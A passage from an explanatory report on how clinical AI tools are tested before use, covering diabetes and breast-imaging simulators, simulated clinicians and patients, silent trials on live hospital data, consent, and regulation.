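People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas is an insulin pump whose software reads a glucose sensor and sets the dose. Too much insulin can push glucose dangerously low, so developers used to test the software on animals before trying it on people. In January 2008 the FDA accepted a computer model, the UVA/Padova simulator, in place of those animal tests. Slides by Cobelli (2022), who helped develop the simulator, show that clinical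 trials still follow the simulated ones.

*The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes a model that divides the body into compartments and calculates how fast glucose and insulin flow between them. Glucose enters the blood from the gut and liver, and leaves it for the brain, muscles and kidneys. Each virtual patient is a list of numbers that sets the speed of these flows. The developers drew 300 such lists at random, 100 each for adults, adolescents and children, from a distribution describing how the numbers vary together.

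In 2008 they had a reliable distribution only for adults without diabetes. They assumed that people with diabetes vary in the same way but have different averages, such as higher glucose output from the liver. To simulate children, they raised the average insulin sensitivity, and to simulate adolescents, they lowered it. The simulated population that the FDA accepted was therefore based partly on educated guesses.

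The first version was weakest at low glucose, where an overdose does its harm. It calculated how fast insulin-sensitive tissue takes up glucose as:

U = (V₀ + V₁ × X) × G / (K + G)

Here X is the effect of insulin, G is the glucose in the tissue, and the other letters are constants that differ between patients. U falls as glucose falls, which slows the drop in glucose. But in real patients, insulin becomes more effective once glucose drops below a certain level. The 2013 version therefore multiplies X by (1 + r × risk), where r is another constant and the risk term is zero at a patient's usual glucose, grows as glucose falls, and stops growing at 60 mg/dl. Without this term, an insulin overdose could look safer in the simulator than it would be in a real patient. The 2013 version also added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it is low.

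They checked the new term on 32 patients whose glucose researchers had deliberately lowered to 50 mg/dl. They fitted a simplified model to the readings above 60 and used it to predict the rest. That model left out the body's hormonal defence against low glucose, so they expected it to predict values that were too low, and it did. This is a weak test, because many wrong models would also have predicted values that were too low.

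Other omissions took longer to fix. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a virtual patient in the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator responded the same way to a given meal at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Real patients' sensitivity to insulin changes over the day, and the simulator did not include this until 2017.

The FDA's decision was still reasonable, because human trials came next and could reveal problems the model missed. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance in the simulator does not guarantee good performance in people. It recommends simulation for testing extreme situations and ruling out poor designs. Simulating a day takes less than two seconds. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists rare, potentially harmful events that simulation can test, such as a sensor dropping out or a patient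 forgetting to enter a meal.

### Predicting the other arm of a trial

Intensive-care patients often have high blood glucose, even without diabetes. In *Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control* (2010), Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues gave a simulator of these patients a harder test, using records from one Belgian hospital in the Glucontrol trial. That trial had randomised patients to a tight glucose target (80 to 110 mg/dl) or a looser one (140 to 180 mg/dl).

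For every hour of each patient's stay, the researchers calculated how sensitive to insulin the patient must have been for the model to reproduce the measured glucose. This series of hourly values is the virtual patient. To simulate a different treatment, they kept the series and changed the insulin. This assumes that the patient's sensitivity would have been the same whatever insulin the nurses gave.

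Randomisation let them test the assumption. They ran the tight protocol on virtual patients from the loose arm and compared the results with the glucose of the real patients in the tight arm, then did the reverse. The simulated results were within 1% to 10% of the real ones. The model's median error in predicting glucose an hour ahead was 3.5%, smaller than the glucose sensors' usual error.

This is much better evidence than a close fit to the data used to build the model, because the virtual patients correctly predicted the effect of a treatment their real counterparts had not received. However, the researchers excluded patients who received no insulin or had too few measurements, which removed 33 of the 175 patients in the tight arm and 106 of the 175 in the loose arm. Randomisation therefore no longer guaranteed that the remaining patients were comparable, although they were similar on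 most recorded measures.

Chase and colleagues write that the study "fully validates" their virtual patients. It supports using them to predict glucose levels, but not survival. An earlier trial found that tight glucose control cut deaths in intensive care by up to 45%, and other researchers had difficulty repeating that result. Even a perfect simulator of glucose could not have settled whether tight control reduces deaths.

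Developers could test virtual septic shock patients in the same way if a trial had randomised patients to two dosing protocols. They would build the virtual patients using data from one arm and try to predict blood pressure, and ideally deaths, in the other arm.

### A simulated breast-imaging trial

The VICTRE project simulated an entire trial, including the people who read the images. An ordinary digital mammogram is a flat X-ray of the breast, while tomosynthesis combines X-rays from many angles into a stack of slices. Siemens had compared the two in 326 women, with 31 radiologists reading the images, to support an application to the FDA. In *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (2018), Badano, Graff and colleagues, all FDA scientists, tried to reproduce the result without real patients or radiologists.

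Their software generated 2,986 breasts with randomly arranged fat, glands, ducts and vessels, and calculated how each would flatten in the machine. It inserted tumours into about two thirds of them and traced the paths of individual X-rays to produce the images. Thirty computer readers, each trained on a different set of images, then scored small regions for signs of a tumour.

The team adjusted the simulated tumours until ordinary mammography performed about as well as in published studies, so mammography's score in the simulation is not a prediction. They did not look at the tomosynthesis results while adjusting the models, so the difference between the two methods is a fair test of the simulation.

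| Change in AUROC with tomosynthesis | Simulated trial | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| All tumours | +0.059 | +0.043 |
| Masses | +0.090 | +0.065 |
| Microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits) | +0.027 | −0.047 |

The overall results agree well, and Badano and colleagues conclude that the FDA would probably have reached a similar decision from the simulation. They also call the results for the two kinds of lesion consistent, because tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with microcalcifications in both trials. But for microcalcifications, tomosynthesis was better in the simulation, while the human trial's estimate of its benefit was negative. The human trial had only 29 calcified lesions, so its negative estimate could be due to chance. Based on the published standard errors, though, chance alone would produce a gap this wide between the two trials only about one time in 50.

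One possible reason is that virtual patients don't move, which may make tiny deposits look sharper than in a real clinic. The simulation also used only one mass shape and one cluster of deposits, and it gave the computer readers the exact location to examine, whereas radiologists have to search.

The simulated trial took 1.75 years instead of about four, used roughly a third of the resources and exposed nobody to radiation. Its readers detected tumours but did not judge whether they were malignant, and it could not measure whether earlier detection saves lives. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes a trial with more than 100,000 patients that is comparing the two technologies in practice.

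### Simulators learned from records

Sepsis affects many organs at once, which makes it hard to describe with equations, so researchers often build simulators from patient records instead. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) closely followed the AI Clinician's method, using the same database and four-hour time blocks. They sorted patients into 716 states, including survival and death.

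As in the AI Clinician, the simulator estimates the chance of each move between states by counting how often real patients made it. It then moves a virtual patient from state to state by random draws until the stay ends. If doctors gave a dose fewer than about 20 times in a state, the simulator treats it as a random choice among the more common doses.

Under the doctors' usual treatment, 78% of virtual patients survive, the same share as when software picks doses at random. Under the best possible rule, 88% survive.

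Choudhary and colleagues explain that doctors make few obviously poor choices and that the simulator excludes the rare ones, so every remaining treatment is reasonable. Part of the explanation may also be that doctors respond to signs that the 716 states leave out, such as mottled skin, and the simulator can't reward them for noticing signs that its virtual patients don't have. The result is therefore not evidence that dosing makes little difference in a real unit. The 88% figure is also not evidence that better dosing would save ten patients in a hundred, because the best rule is the one that looks best in confounded records. Choudhary and colleagues say that nobody should use the simulator to guide treatment.

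The simulator's survival rate is close to the 77% in the records, but this is weak evidence that the simulator is realistic, because one built by counting reproduces averages almost automatically. Suppose 100 patients spend a total of 200 blocks in an unstable state. They remain unstable after 100 of those blocks, recover after 80 and die after 20. The simulator will give an unstable patient a 50% chance of staying unstable, a 40% chance of recovering and a 10% chance of dying. Over the whole stay, 20% of virtual patients will die, exactly as in the records, even if the state lumps together patients who need opposite treatments. This arithmetic largely explains the close match that the AI Clinician's developers found between virtual and recorded mortality.

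Under the doctors' usual treatment, virtual patients stay for an average of 9.2 blocks, about 16 hours shorter than the 13.3 blocks in the records, although by the same arithmetic the lengths of stay should also match. Removing the rare treatments probably changed the course of the illness as well as the choice of doses.

Choudhary and colleagues built ICU-Sepsis to compare learning methods, and it is useful for that. They tested five standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on it. The best reached 86% survival and the worst 79%, hardly better than choosing treatments at random. Each algorithm needed more than 100,000 virtual patients before its results stabilized, far more than the number of real patients whose data the simulator was built from.

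### Queues, beds and staff

A tool's alarms compete with everything else that staff have to do. Suppose one nurse answers all the sepsis alarms in a hospital and each takes ten minutes on average, so the nurse can handle six an hour. If alarms arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula gives the average wait in hours before the nurse gets to an alarm:

wait = a / (6 × (6 − a))

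where a is the number of alarms an hour. Three alarms an hour mean a wait of ten minutes, and five mean a wait of 50. At six an hour the queue keeps growing. A hospital that lowers the alarm threshold to catch more cases could therefore end up treating most of them later.

Researchers use discrete-event simulation to model shift changes, urgent cases that jump the queue and bed shortages, which the formula can't account for. The program keeps a list of coming events, such as an arrival, an alarm or a nurse becoming free. It jumps to the next event, updates the queues and adds any new events that result. After thousands of simulated days, researchers can compare waiting times with and without the tool. Other models move patients between states of health, or represent each patient and staff member as a separate agent with rules of behaviour.

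Lam found that 21 studies, the fewer than 3% mentioned earlier, had tested decision support tools with models of this sort. One chose the threshold for a sepsis alarm by weighing false alarms against missed cases. Others simulated how stroke patients reach clot-dissolving treatment, or how COVID-19 patients are divided between intensive care and general wards. The search dates from May 2023, so it missed nearly all work on current language models.

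Nineteen of the 21 studies estimated effects on patients, ten looked at processes such as waiting, and six looked at costs. None estimated effects on staff, such as burnout. Only five used any information about staff as an input, such as how likely clinicians are to see an alert and follow it. This is a serious gap because a tool that gives advice can affect patients only through what staff do with that advice.

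Lam's team recorded each model's purpose, method, inputs and outputs, but not whether its predictions were correct after a hospital adopted the tool. A model that reproduces last year's waiting times can still wrongly predict how staff will respond to a new alarm.

### Simulated clinicians

In *Establishing Rigorous and Cost-effective Clinical Trials for Artificial Intelligence Models*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024) simulated clinicians to try to predict how real ones would respond to an AI tool. They first asked 125 clinicians from 14 medical centres in China to diagnose sepsis from stored MIMIC cases. Each clinician made a preliminary diagnosis, could look at further tests, and then made a final diagnosis. They had no help with some cases, while for others they saw either the output of an AI tool with an AUROC of 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, or random output presented as if it came from a tool.

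Random output raised the clinicians' AUROC from 0.645 to 0.678, perhaps because disagreement made them look more carefully. The real tools raised it by 0.02 to 0.11. A tool can therefore seem to help when clinicians are merely being more careful, and a comparison with unaided clinicians won't reveal this. When clinicians knew which tool they were using, they were more accurate with the middling one (69%) than with the best one (66%).

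Gao and colleagues used 6,000 of these diagnoses to build VC-MedAI, a set of programs that imitate clinicians. The programs take in a clinician's age, sex, rank, experience and department, the quality and output of the AI tool, and the patient's record. They predict the clinician's diagnosis, how long it will take and which test results the clinician will open. The researchers then collected another 1,500 diagnoses with a new tool and compared them with the predictions.

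| | How the virtual clinicians compared with real ones |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy of diagnosis | Within 3% |
| Final diagnosis in each case | Predicted with an AUROC of 0.82 |
| Time taken for the final diagnosis | Typical error of 26% |
| Test results opened per case | 6.5, against 5.1 for real clinicians |

The new tool delayed real clinicians' detection of sepsis by about four and a half minutes on average, and VC-MedAI produced almost exactly the same delay. Simulating all 7,500 diagnoses took less than five hours. Gao and colleagues conclude that virtual clinicians can replicate the findings of real clinical trials.

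That conclusion goes too far. The human trials that VC-MedAI imitated used stored cases, so no diagnosis could affect a patient, and the researchers inferred that patients would benefit from earlier detection. The test was also fairly easy. One of the two groups of patients had already appeared in the data used to build the simulator, the clinicians seem to have come from the same pool, and the new tool was about as accurate as the best of the old ones. The average error was only 3%, but the clinicians' accuracy with the middling tool and with the best one also differed little, so a developer who used VC-MedAI to choose between those two could easily pick the wrong one.

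Gao and colleagues also offer a general version that ignores the patient's details, for use with other diseases, but they built and tested it only on sepsis. Clinicians might respond differently to a suspected cancer, where they have days to decide, or to a language model that produces fluent arguments for its diagnosis.

### Real clinicians in a mock ward

In the mock-ward experiment described earlier, the researchers knew which advice was dangerous, so they could measure, without putting anyone at risk, how often doctors followed it. Such an experiment also needs safe advice, because otherwise a doctor who rejected everything would look perfectly safe while gaining nothing from the tool.

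The danger on a real ward also depends on how often the tool gives dangerous advice. If it does so once in 100 recommendations, and doctors in the mock ward follow one dangerous recommendation in ten, then about one recommendation in 1,000 will lead to a dangerous dose. The real rate may be higher, because a doctor who has just seen 99 sensible recommendations will probably be less alert than one in an experiment where the tool gives bad advice for several of the six patients. Doctors in a mock ward also know that they are being watched and that the patient is a mannequin.

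Experiments with real clinicians have exposed failures that a test of the software alone would miss. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite two such experiments. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and in both conditions they did worse than the AI alone. In the other, doctors with a language model did only slightly better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than either group. A simulation in which clinicians always took good advice would have predicted large gains in both cases.

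### Language models in the role of patients

Using a language model to play the patient is much cheaper than recruiting people, and developers can run thousands of conversations overnight. Bean and colleagues compared such simulated users directly with human ones. Their study is a good test of the simulation, but it does not test decision support for clinicians, because the participants were members of the public deciding what to do about symptoms at home.

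Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions to consider. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

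When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

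| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model from the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the person's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first drop happened largely because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person gave only part of the necessary information in their opening message, and in nine of those they never mentioned any more symptoms. The models made mistakes too. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

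The second drop happened after the model had given a useful answer. On average the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each person. Each simulated user received the scenario and the same two questions, and had to consult another model before answering. In 300 conversations, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time. They identified conditions less accurately than the models did alone, so the simulation reproduced the finding that conversation causes errors, but it greatly underestimated how many.

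The simulation also did not predict well which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated users scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only two to three points higher on choosing a course of action, depending on the model. For naming conditions, simulated and human scores were unrelated. Simulated users also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

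Examination questions were no better a guide. The researchers picked 236 questions on the same conditions from a standard medical benchmark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario, while people using it scored below 20% on the scenario.

The study was itself partly artificial, because participants were imagining an illness. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. The researchers added the simulated users after registering their plan, and ten conversations per combination give only a rough score. The three models are also more than two years old, and current ones are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether people would do better with them. A model that asked more questions might prevent much of the first drop, and one that gave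 a single clear recommendation might reduce the second if people followed it.

Doctors should be better than the public at choosing which symptoms to mention, so the first drop is probably smaller when doctors use a language model. The two experiments with radiologists and doctors suggest that the second drop affects them too. Developers could make simulated users more realistic by telling them to forget symptoms or ignore good advice, but would first have to study conversations with real people to learn how often this should happen.

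## Running a tool silently on live hospital data

A silent trial, in which staff never see the tool's output, can show whether a tool that did well on stored records still does well on live hospital data. Accuracy fell in most of the published trials described below, in one case to the level of guessing.

### Connecting the tool to the live record

Hospitals often keep more than one copy of their records. Staff work in the live system, and software copies its data into a research warehouse, rearranging and tidying them on the way. Developers usually train and test tools on the warehouse data. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) explains that new entries at the University of Michigan took between a day and a week to reach the warehouse. A tool meant to warn staff the same day therefore needs a separate connection to the live system.

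*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes how Stanford built such a connection. A prediction starts either when a clinician clicks something, such as signing an order for a blood test, or on a timer, such as every 15 minutes for all the patients on a ward. The software requests the patient's current data, converts them into the form the model was trained on, and calculates the prediction. In normal use it would send the result to the clinician's screen, but in a silent trial it only stores the result, with the time and the inputs. A second program later checks the outcome. For a prediction of readmission within 30 days, for example, it checks after 30 days whether the patient was readmitted. Running 12 models this way for five weeks cost less than $300 in computing, not counting the specialists who set up and maintain the system.

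A silent trial limits the tool to what is in the record at the time. It can also reveal that developers chose their test patients badly. For example, they may have left out everyone who later moved to another hospital. A live tool can't exclude those patients, because no one yet knows who will move.

Hiding the output also keeps it from affecting the outcomes used to evaluate the tool. Corbin and colleagues' models predict whether a laboratory test will come back abnormal, so that doctors can skip tests whose results are predictable. If doctors saw the predictions and cancelled those tests, researchers would have no results for checking the most confident predictions. In a silent trial, the laboratory still runs every test that doctors would have ordered without the tool.

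The model has to stay the same during a silent run, since otherwise the score is an average over several versions. The result also applies only to the version that ran. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (Shamout, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that a preliminary version of the part of the system that reads chest X-rays made accurate predictions in real time at a New York hospital during the first wave of the pandemic. But the final system combines X-rays with laboratory results and vital signs.

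### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

Researchers should choose the alarm threshold before the trial begins. Ötles and colleagues set theirs using patients' scores from two years earlier. The hospital also needs a rule for when to go ahead and when to stop, because people who have spent a year building a tool can easily persuade themselves that a disappointing result is good enough. For a sepsis alarm, it might go ahead only if the tool catches at least half of the cases before treatment starts and raises no more than ten alarms per ward per day, and stop immediately if an important input fails to arrive.

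The rule also determines how long the trial must run. Suppose the true sensitivity is about 60% and the hospital wants to estimate it to within ten percentage points either way. The usual formula gives the number of patients with sepsis it needs:

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92

On a ward where 40 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, that means following about 2,300 patients. Rarer conditions take much longer.

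Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final decision on the silent result, where there is one, instead of the retrospective score. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers use different terms for silent trials, report them in different ways and have no formal guidance to follow. An international group called CANAIRI is developing guidance. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), its members argue that hospitals underuse silent trials and could also use them to choose thresholds and check whether a tool is fair to local patients.

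### A kidney tool that flagged every scan

The most dramatic published failure comes from a children's hospital in Toronto. Some infants have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. It often goes away, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery, and identifying them can take years of scans and some painful tests. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads an ultrasound image and predicts whether the child will need an operation. The team trained it on scans from 294 children, set the threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, and ran it silently from August to December 2020.

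| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scans kept out of training | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with age and side of kidney added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with images converted (and age and side) | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney, healthy or not. The team suspected dataset shift, a difference between the data used to build a tool and the data it receives in use. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old rather than 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. But adding each child's age and the side of the kidney to the model's inputs made almost no difference.

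The real fault was the file format. The model had been trained only on JPEG files, which discard some fine detail to save space, while the new images were PNG files, which keep it. The difference is slight to the human eye, but when the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs and reran the model, AUROC rose from about 0.5 to 0.85.

The team used the same scans to find the fault and to show that they had fixed it, so the 0.85 is not an independent result. They then retrained the model on the old and new scans and ran a second silent trial on 711 more, which gave the 0.91. The second result is much better evidence, though the confidence intervals are probably too narrow because the researchers treated repeat scans of the same child as independent.

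Fixing the images also did not fully restore the threshold's intended performance. The threshold was meant to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, but after the fix it caught 98% and wrongly flagged about two thirds of the unobstructed ones. Even in the second trial, only about one flag in five was correct. A doctor could still use such a tool to rule out surgery, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to order an invasive test.

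Kwong and colleagues also checked the model separately by sex, side of the swollen kidney, ultrasound machine and postal area. Sensitivity was at least 95% in every group that had obstructed kidneys. They write that specificity was above 50% in all of them, but it was 48% in their figures for children whose left kidney was swollen.

The team could have kept replaying the hospital's old JPEG files indefinitely and still got a result of 0.90. If they had gone straight to a live trial, doctors would have seen a warning about every child.

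### Twelve models that all lost ground

Corbin and colleagues' results are more typical. They trained 12 models on Stanford records from 2015 to 2021 and ran them silently from 11 January to 15 February 2023. AUROC fell for all 12 models, by 0.05 on average. The smallest drop was for the calcium model, from 0.80 to 0.79, and the largest was for the sodium model, from 0.79 to 0.71. The potassium model dropped from 0.67 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

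The researchers suggest three possible reasons: patients or practice had changed since 2021, some data that looked available in the warehouse were not there in time, and the conversion from live data to the model's format was imperfect. They found that the models did better when more inputs were available, which fits the second reason, but they did not measure how much each reason contributed. Patients had also changed; the average age in the magnesium group, for instance, was 53 in the old records and 62 in the live ones.

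### Separating the passage of time from the data system

Ötles and colleagues found a way to separate these causes. Their model estimates each patient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and spreads in hospitals. It ran silently at the University of Michigan from July 2020 to June 2021, on 26,864 hospital stays. Once the same patients' data had reached the research warehouse, the researchers ran the model on that version too, which gave them three scores.

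| Patients | Source of the data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live system | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows use the same data system in different years, so the difference between them is the effect of time. The last two rows cover the same patients through different systems, so the difference is the effect of the system:

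- loss over time: 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005
- loss from the data system: 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016
- total loss: 0.778 − 0.767 = 0.011

The model's AUROC was slightly higher on the newer patients, despite the pandemic, and the whole loss in AUROC came from the data system. The Brier score, however, worsened by 0.023 over time and by only 0.003 because of the data system. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so lower is better. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, but its predicted risks had become less accurate.

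Those figures were poor to begin with. Only 0.7% of patients caught the infection, so assigning everyone a risk of 0.7% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.007. The researchers scored each stay by its highest daily risk, which makes the result look worse, but the outputs still should not be read as probabilities.

The AUROC losses are also too small to be sure of. The live year had only 188 infections, and the 95% confidence interval for the total loss runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no loss. Ötles and colleagues conclude that the gap was mainly due to the data system, but their figures don't support so strong a conclusion. The interval for the part due to the system may be wider than necessary, because the researchers resampled the two sets of scores separately even though both came from the same patients. They also picked the live patients from the hospital's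 list of who was in a bed but the earlier ones by an administrative code, so their split counts any effect of that change as an effect of time.

The method was most valuable for leading the team to particular faults. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 20% differed between the live and warehouse versions on more than 1% of patient days. The team replaced one group of live inputs at a time with its warehouse version. In the first half of the trial, replacing the medication history raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, and no other group had nearly as large an effect.

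Some of these faults are easy to repair, such as the two systems processing the codes for patients' locations differently. Others come from the way hospitals work. Doctors change or cancel drug orders, and the flag marking a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. The warehouse holds the corrected records, which did not exist when the tool had to run. The team therefore replaced drug orders with records of the drugs nurses gave, which reach the tool later but change less.

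The live system also failed to run on 10 of 356 days. In 46 hospital stays, the risks calculated from live and warehouse data differed by more than 0.5, and 41 of those stays included many days when the system had failed. No replay would have predicted these failures, and a hospital that relied on the tool would need a plan for days without it.

### Side effects of cancer drugs

Silent trials of language models are newer. Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that release the immune system to attack a tumour, but in up to 40% of patients the immune system also attacks healthy organs. Doctors often mention these side effects only in their written notes. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to look for six of these side effects in the notes, including inflammation of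 the lungs and the heart. Language models decide in turn whether the note describes the side effect, how severe it is, whether the doctor blames the drug and how certain the doctor seems. The system runs each of the first two steps three times, and another model settles any disagreement.

The researchers measured accuracy by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a score with a maximum of 1. On 263 old notes, F1 was 0.92 for detecting current side effects and 0.91 for past ones. When the system ran silently on 884 new notes from May to July 2025, F1 fell to 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

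The two pairs of figures are not quite comparable, because the silent scores pool the answers about severity, blame and certainty. But on the old notes each of those answers had an F1 between 0.91 and 0.94, so pooling them would have given a similar figure to detection alone. Pooling therefore does not explain the large fall in scores. The system did worst on severity, where its grades matched the human reviewer's in 62% of the new notes.

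Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to changes in how doctors write and in the mix of patients. A change in the mix alone can lower F1 substantially. If a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, its F1 is 0.90 when half the notes describe a side effect. When only one in ten does, its F1 is 0.79, by the version of the measure that the researchers used for the old notes, even though the system is no worse at reading them. Part of the fall may also reflect an inflated score on the 263 old notes, since the team compared many combinations of models on them and reported the best, which tends to overstate performance. Running the system on a new sample of old notes would have helped to separate these explanations, much as Ötles and colleagues did with their warehouse.

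Not every tool gets worse. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Schinkel and colleagues monitored a tool for guiding the use of blood cultures in real time, with its output hidden. They found that its performance stayed stable even as conditions in the hospital changed. The losses above range from 0.01 to 0.40 in AUROC and depend on local details such as a file format, so a hospital can't estimate live performance by subtracting a standard amount from a retrospective score.

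### What hidden output cannot show

A silent trial can measure how many alarms a tool would raise and how quickly. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends checking both, because too many alarms or too long a delay can make a tool impractical. A hospital could put the hourly number of alarms into a model of the nurses' queue, but it would still have to guess how long staff would spend on each alarm and how many they would ignore. Similarly, Yousef and colleagues argue that running software for pathologists silently may suggest that it would save time, but can't establish that it does.

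People may also get more from a tool than its silent score suggests. Gallifant and colleagues gave 17 research staff 20 notes to review, some with the system's help and some without. With help, staff spent 2.7 fewer minutes per note on average, got every detail right more often, and agreed with each other far more. Their accuracy on severity alone did not clearly change. The agreement is limited evidence of quality, because people who copy the same suggestion will agree even when it is wrong.

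For the sepsis tool that recommends doses, a silent trial produces new records with better timing. But patients get the doses their doctors choose, so estimating the tool's benefit still requires off-policy evaluation. *AI as an intervention* therefore recommends using both methods before a randomised trial.

Silent running can still expose dangerous recommendations and broken inputs. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a paper on choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat, suggests also counting how often a patient is unlike any the tool has data on. Because the patients are still in hospital, researchers can ask staff to record details missing from old records, such as mottled skin or the reason for a dose, which would reduce hidden confounding.

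### Consent

The main argument for running a silent trial without asking each patient for consent is that patients get the care they would have had anyway. There is also a scientific reason. The sickest patients are often unable to consent, so a trial limited to those who can would test the tool on an unrepresentative group. Stanford treated its use of live data as quality improvement, part of running the hospital, while Michigan's ethics board approved the infection study as research.

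The remaining risk is to privacy, because a live connection lets software read the identified records of everyone on a ward. Stanford keeps the data on its internal network, and the Toronto kidney program works without sending anything over the internet. A patient may still object to a hospital using their records to develop a product.

Telling patients about a silent trial is less demanding than asking for their consent. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that disclosure is the minimum when a trial may affect clinical decisions. A properly silent trial does not affect them, so the argument doesn't directly apply. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* sets a wider standard. It does not require a signed form for every background algorithm, but it says patients should generally know when their data serve a purpose beyond ordinary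 care. Testing an unproven tool is such a purpose. A notice with a way to opt out would meet that standard with little burden on the trial, provided that few people opted out.

Kwong and colleagues surveyed 44 families, and 68% supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others worried that it would replace the doctor or felt they knew too little about it. The team used the answers to decide what to explain to families before any live trial.

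### When a hidden alarm may be right

Suppose a sepsis tool running silently gives a very high score to a patient whom nobody is treating for sepsis. If the researchers keep that warning to themselves, the patient may die.

Hospitals first run a tool silently because nobody yet knows whether its warnings are reliable. In the first Toronto trial, passing on every alarm would have worried every child's family. Even correct alarms may tell staff nothing new. In the University of Michigan's test of the original Epic sepsis model, only about one alarm in 38 concerned a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Acting on the other 37 would have taken staff away from other patients and given some people drugs they didn't need.

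This argument weakens as results come in. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, which discusses software that predicts suicide, suggests that if AI predictions are reliable and valid, the harm they predict may count as foreseeable, and clinicians are expected to act on foreseeable harm. Nobody can say at the start of a silent trial that a tool's predictions are reliable, but if the results show that they are, continuing to hide the predictions becomes harder to defend. This is another reason to fix the length of the trial in advance and look at the results partway through.

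Many teams could avoid the dilemma by keeping everyone from looking at individual scores until the outcomes are known. This works fairly well for sepsis, where the outcome is usually clear within days, but badly for slower diseases. If a silent tool marks a shadow on a scan and a researcher finds six months later that nobody followed it up, the patient may still have a treatable cancer. The team then needs a way to have a specialist review the scan and contact the patient. *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* reports that doctors raised a similar problem with visible AI findings, where a duty to disclose an unexpected risk can conflict with a patient's right not to know.

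One compromise is to have a clinician outside the treating team check only the most extreme scores and call the ward if the chart shows that the patient is in danger. The decision to call then rests on the clinician's reading of the record rather than on an untested score. These calls make the trial slightly less silent, because some of the patients with the highest scores will get treatment they would otherwise have missed. If that treatment prevents the predicted harm, a correct alarm may look false. Researchers can limit this problem by recording each call and analysing the results with and without those patients.

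## When regulators require evidence from real patients

A hospital that has finished a silent trial can start showing the tool's output to staff, and a company with good results on stored records can apply to sell its product. The law seldom requires either of them to prove first that the tool improves patients' outcomes. In the United States, companies bring most AI devices to market without a prospective trial. EU law requires a study in patients by default only for the highest-risk devices, and Britain still applies older rules that treat much software as low-risk. Anyone who runs a live trial needs separate permission.

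### Decision support that escapes US device law

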